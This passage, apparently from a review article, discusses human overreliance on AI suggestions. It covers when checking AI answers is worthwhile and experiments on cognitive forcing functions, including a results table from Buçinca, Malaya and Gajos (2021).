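- **Visibility of the error.** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

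The line worked because people could check it against the maze. Anyone who follows an unbroken path from the start to an exit knows that the exit is right, no matter how the AI found it. Some engineering outputs allow a similar check. A controller can compare a proposed route with the positions of other aircraft, and an engineer can check that predicted stresses balance the applied load. Neither check requires an explanation of the network, and neither becomes harder if the network is larger. A heatmap of a chest X-ray doesn't let the reader check the network's answer in this way.

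The idea of weighing effort against benefit also suggests a problem with very accurate systems. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × loss from accepting it > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an accepted error takes 200 seconds to correct, checking an answer saves time on average only if the check takes less than 10 seconds. If the AI is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, the limit is one second, so an explanation would have to make checking ten times faster to have the same effect. In a safety-critical system, the loss from an accepted error is so large that checking is nearly always worthwhile, but an operator who has not seen an error for months may not feel that it is. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI at 80 per cent accuracy, so they did not test how the error rate affects checking.

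### Making people think first

A second remedy is to stop people from accepting an answer automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people pause before they decide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the decisions of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

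| Average result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong AI suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Perceived complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Making people think first reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it does not show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

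Operators in many cockpits and control rooms cannot wait 30 seconds, and participants found the systems that made them think first more complex. On average, they did not like or trust these systems significantly less, but across the experiment, participants who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose a display based on users' preferences could easily pick the more dangerous one.

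Making people think first may also look worse as the AI improves. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw explanations at once and about 67 per cent of the time if they had to think first. If these rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, making people think first would prevent eight accepted errors in 1,000 decisions but result in about 38 fewer correct decisions overall. This is the opening example in reverse, and an organisation that looked only at average accuracy would remove the safeguard.

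Newer studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three ways of making people think first failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. These methods were least effective for people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested several displays on 108 people choosing meals for diabetes. When the AI was wrong, people who had first chosen correctly switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. Questions prompting people to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve their accuracy. However, each display had only 18 users, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

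*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of partial solutions, which leave people to finish the work themselves. Partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with an answer that had no explanation. Complete solutions reduced it further, perhaps because people could check every step.
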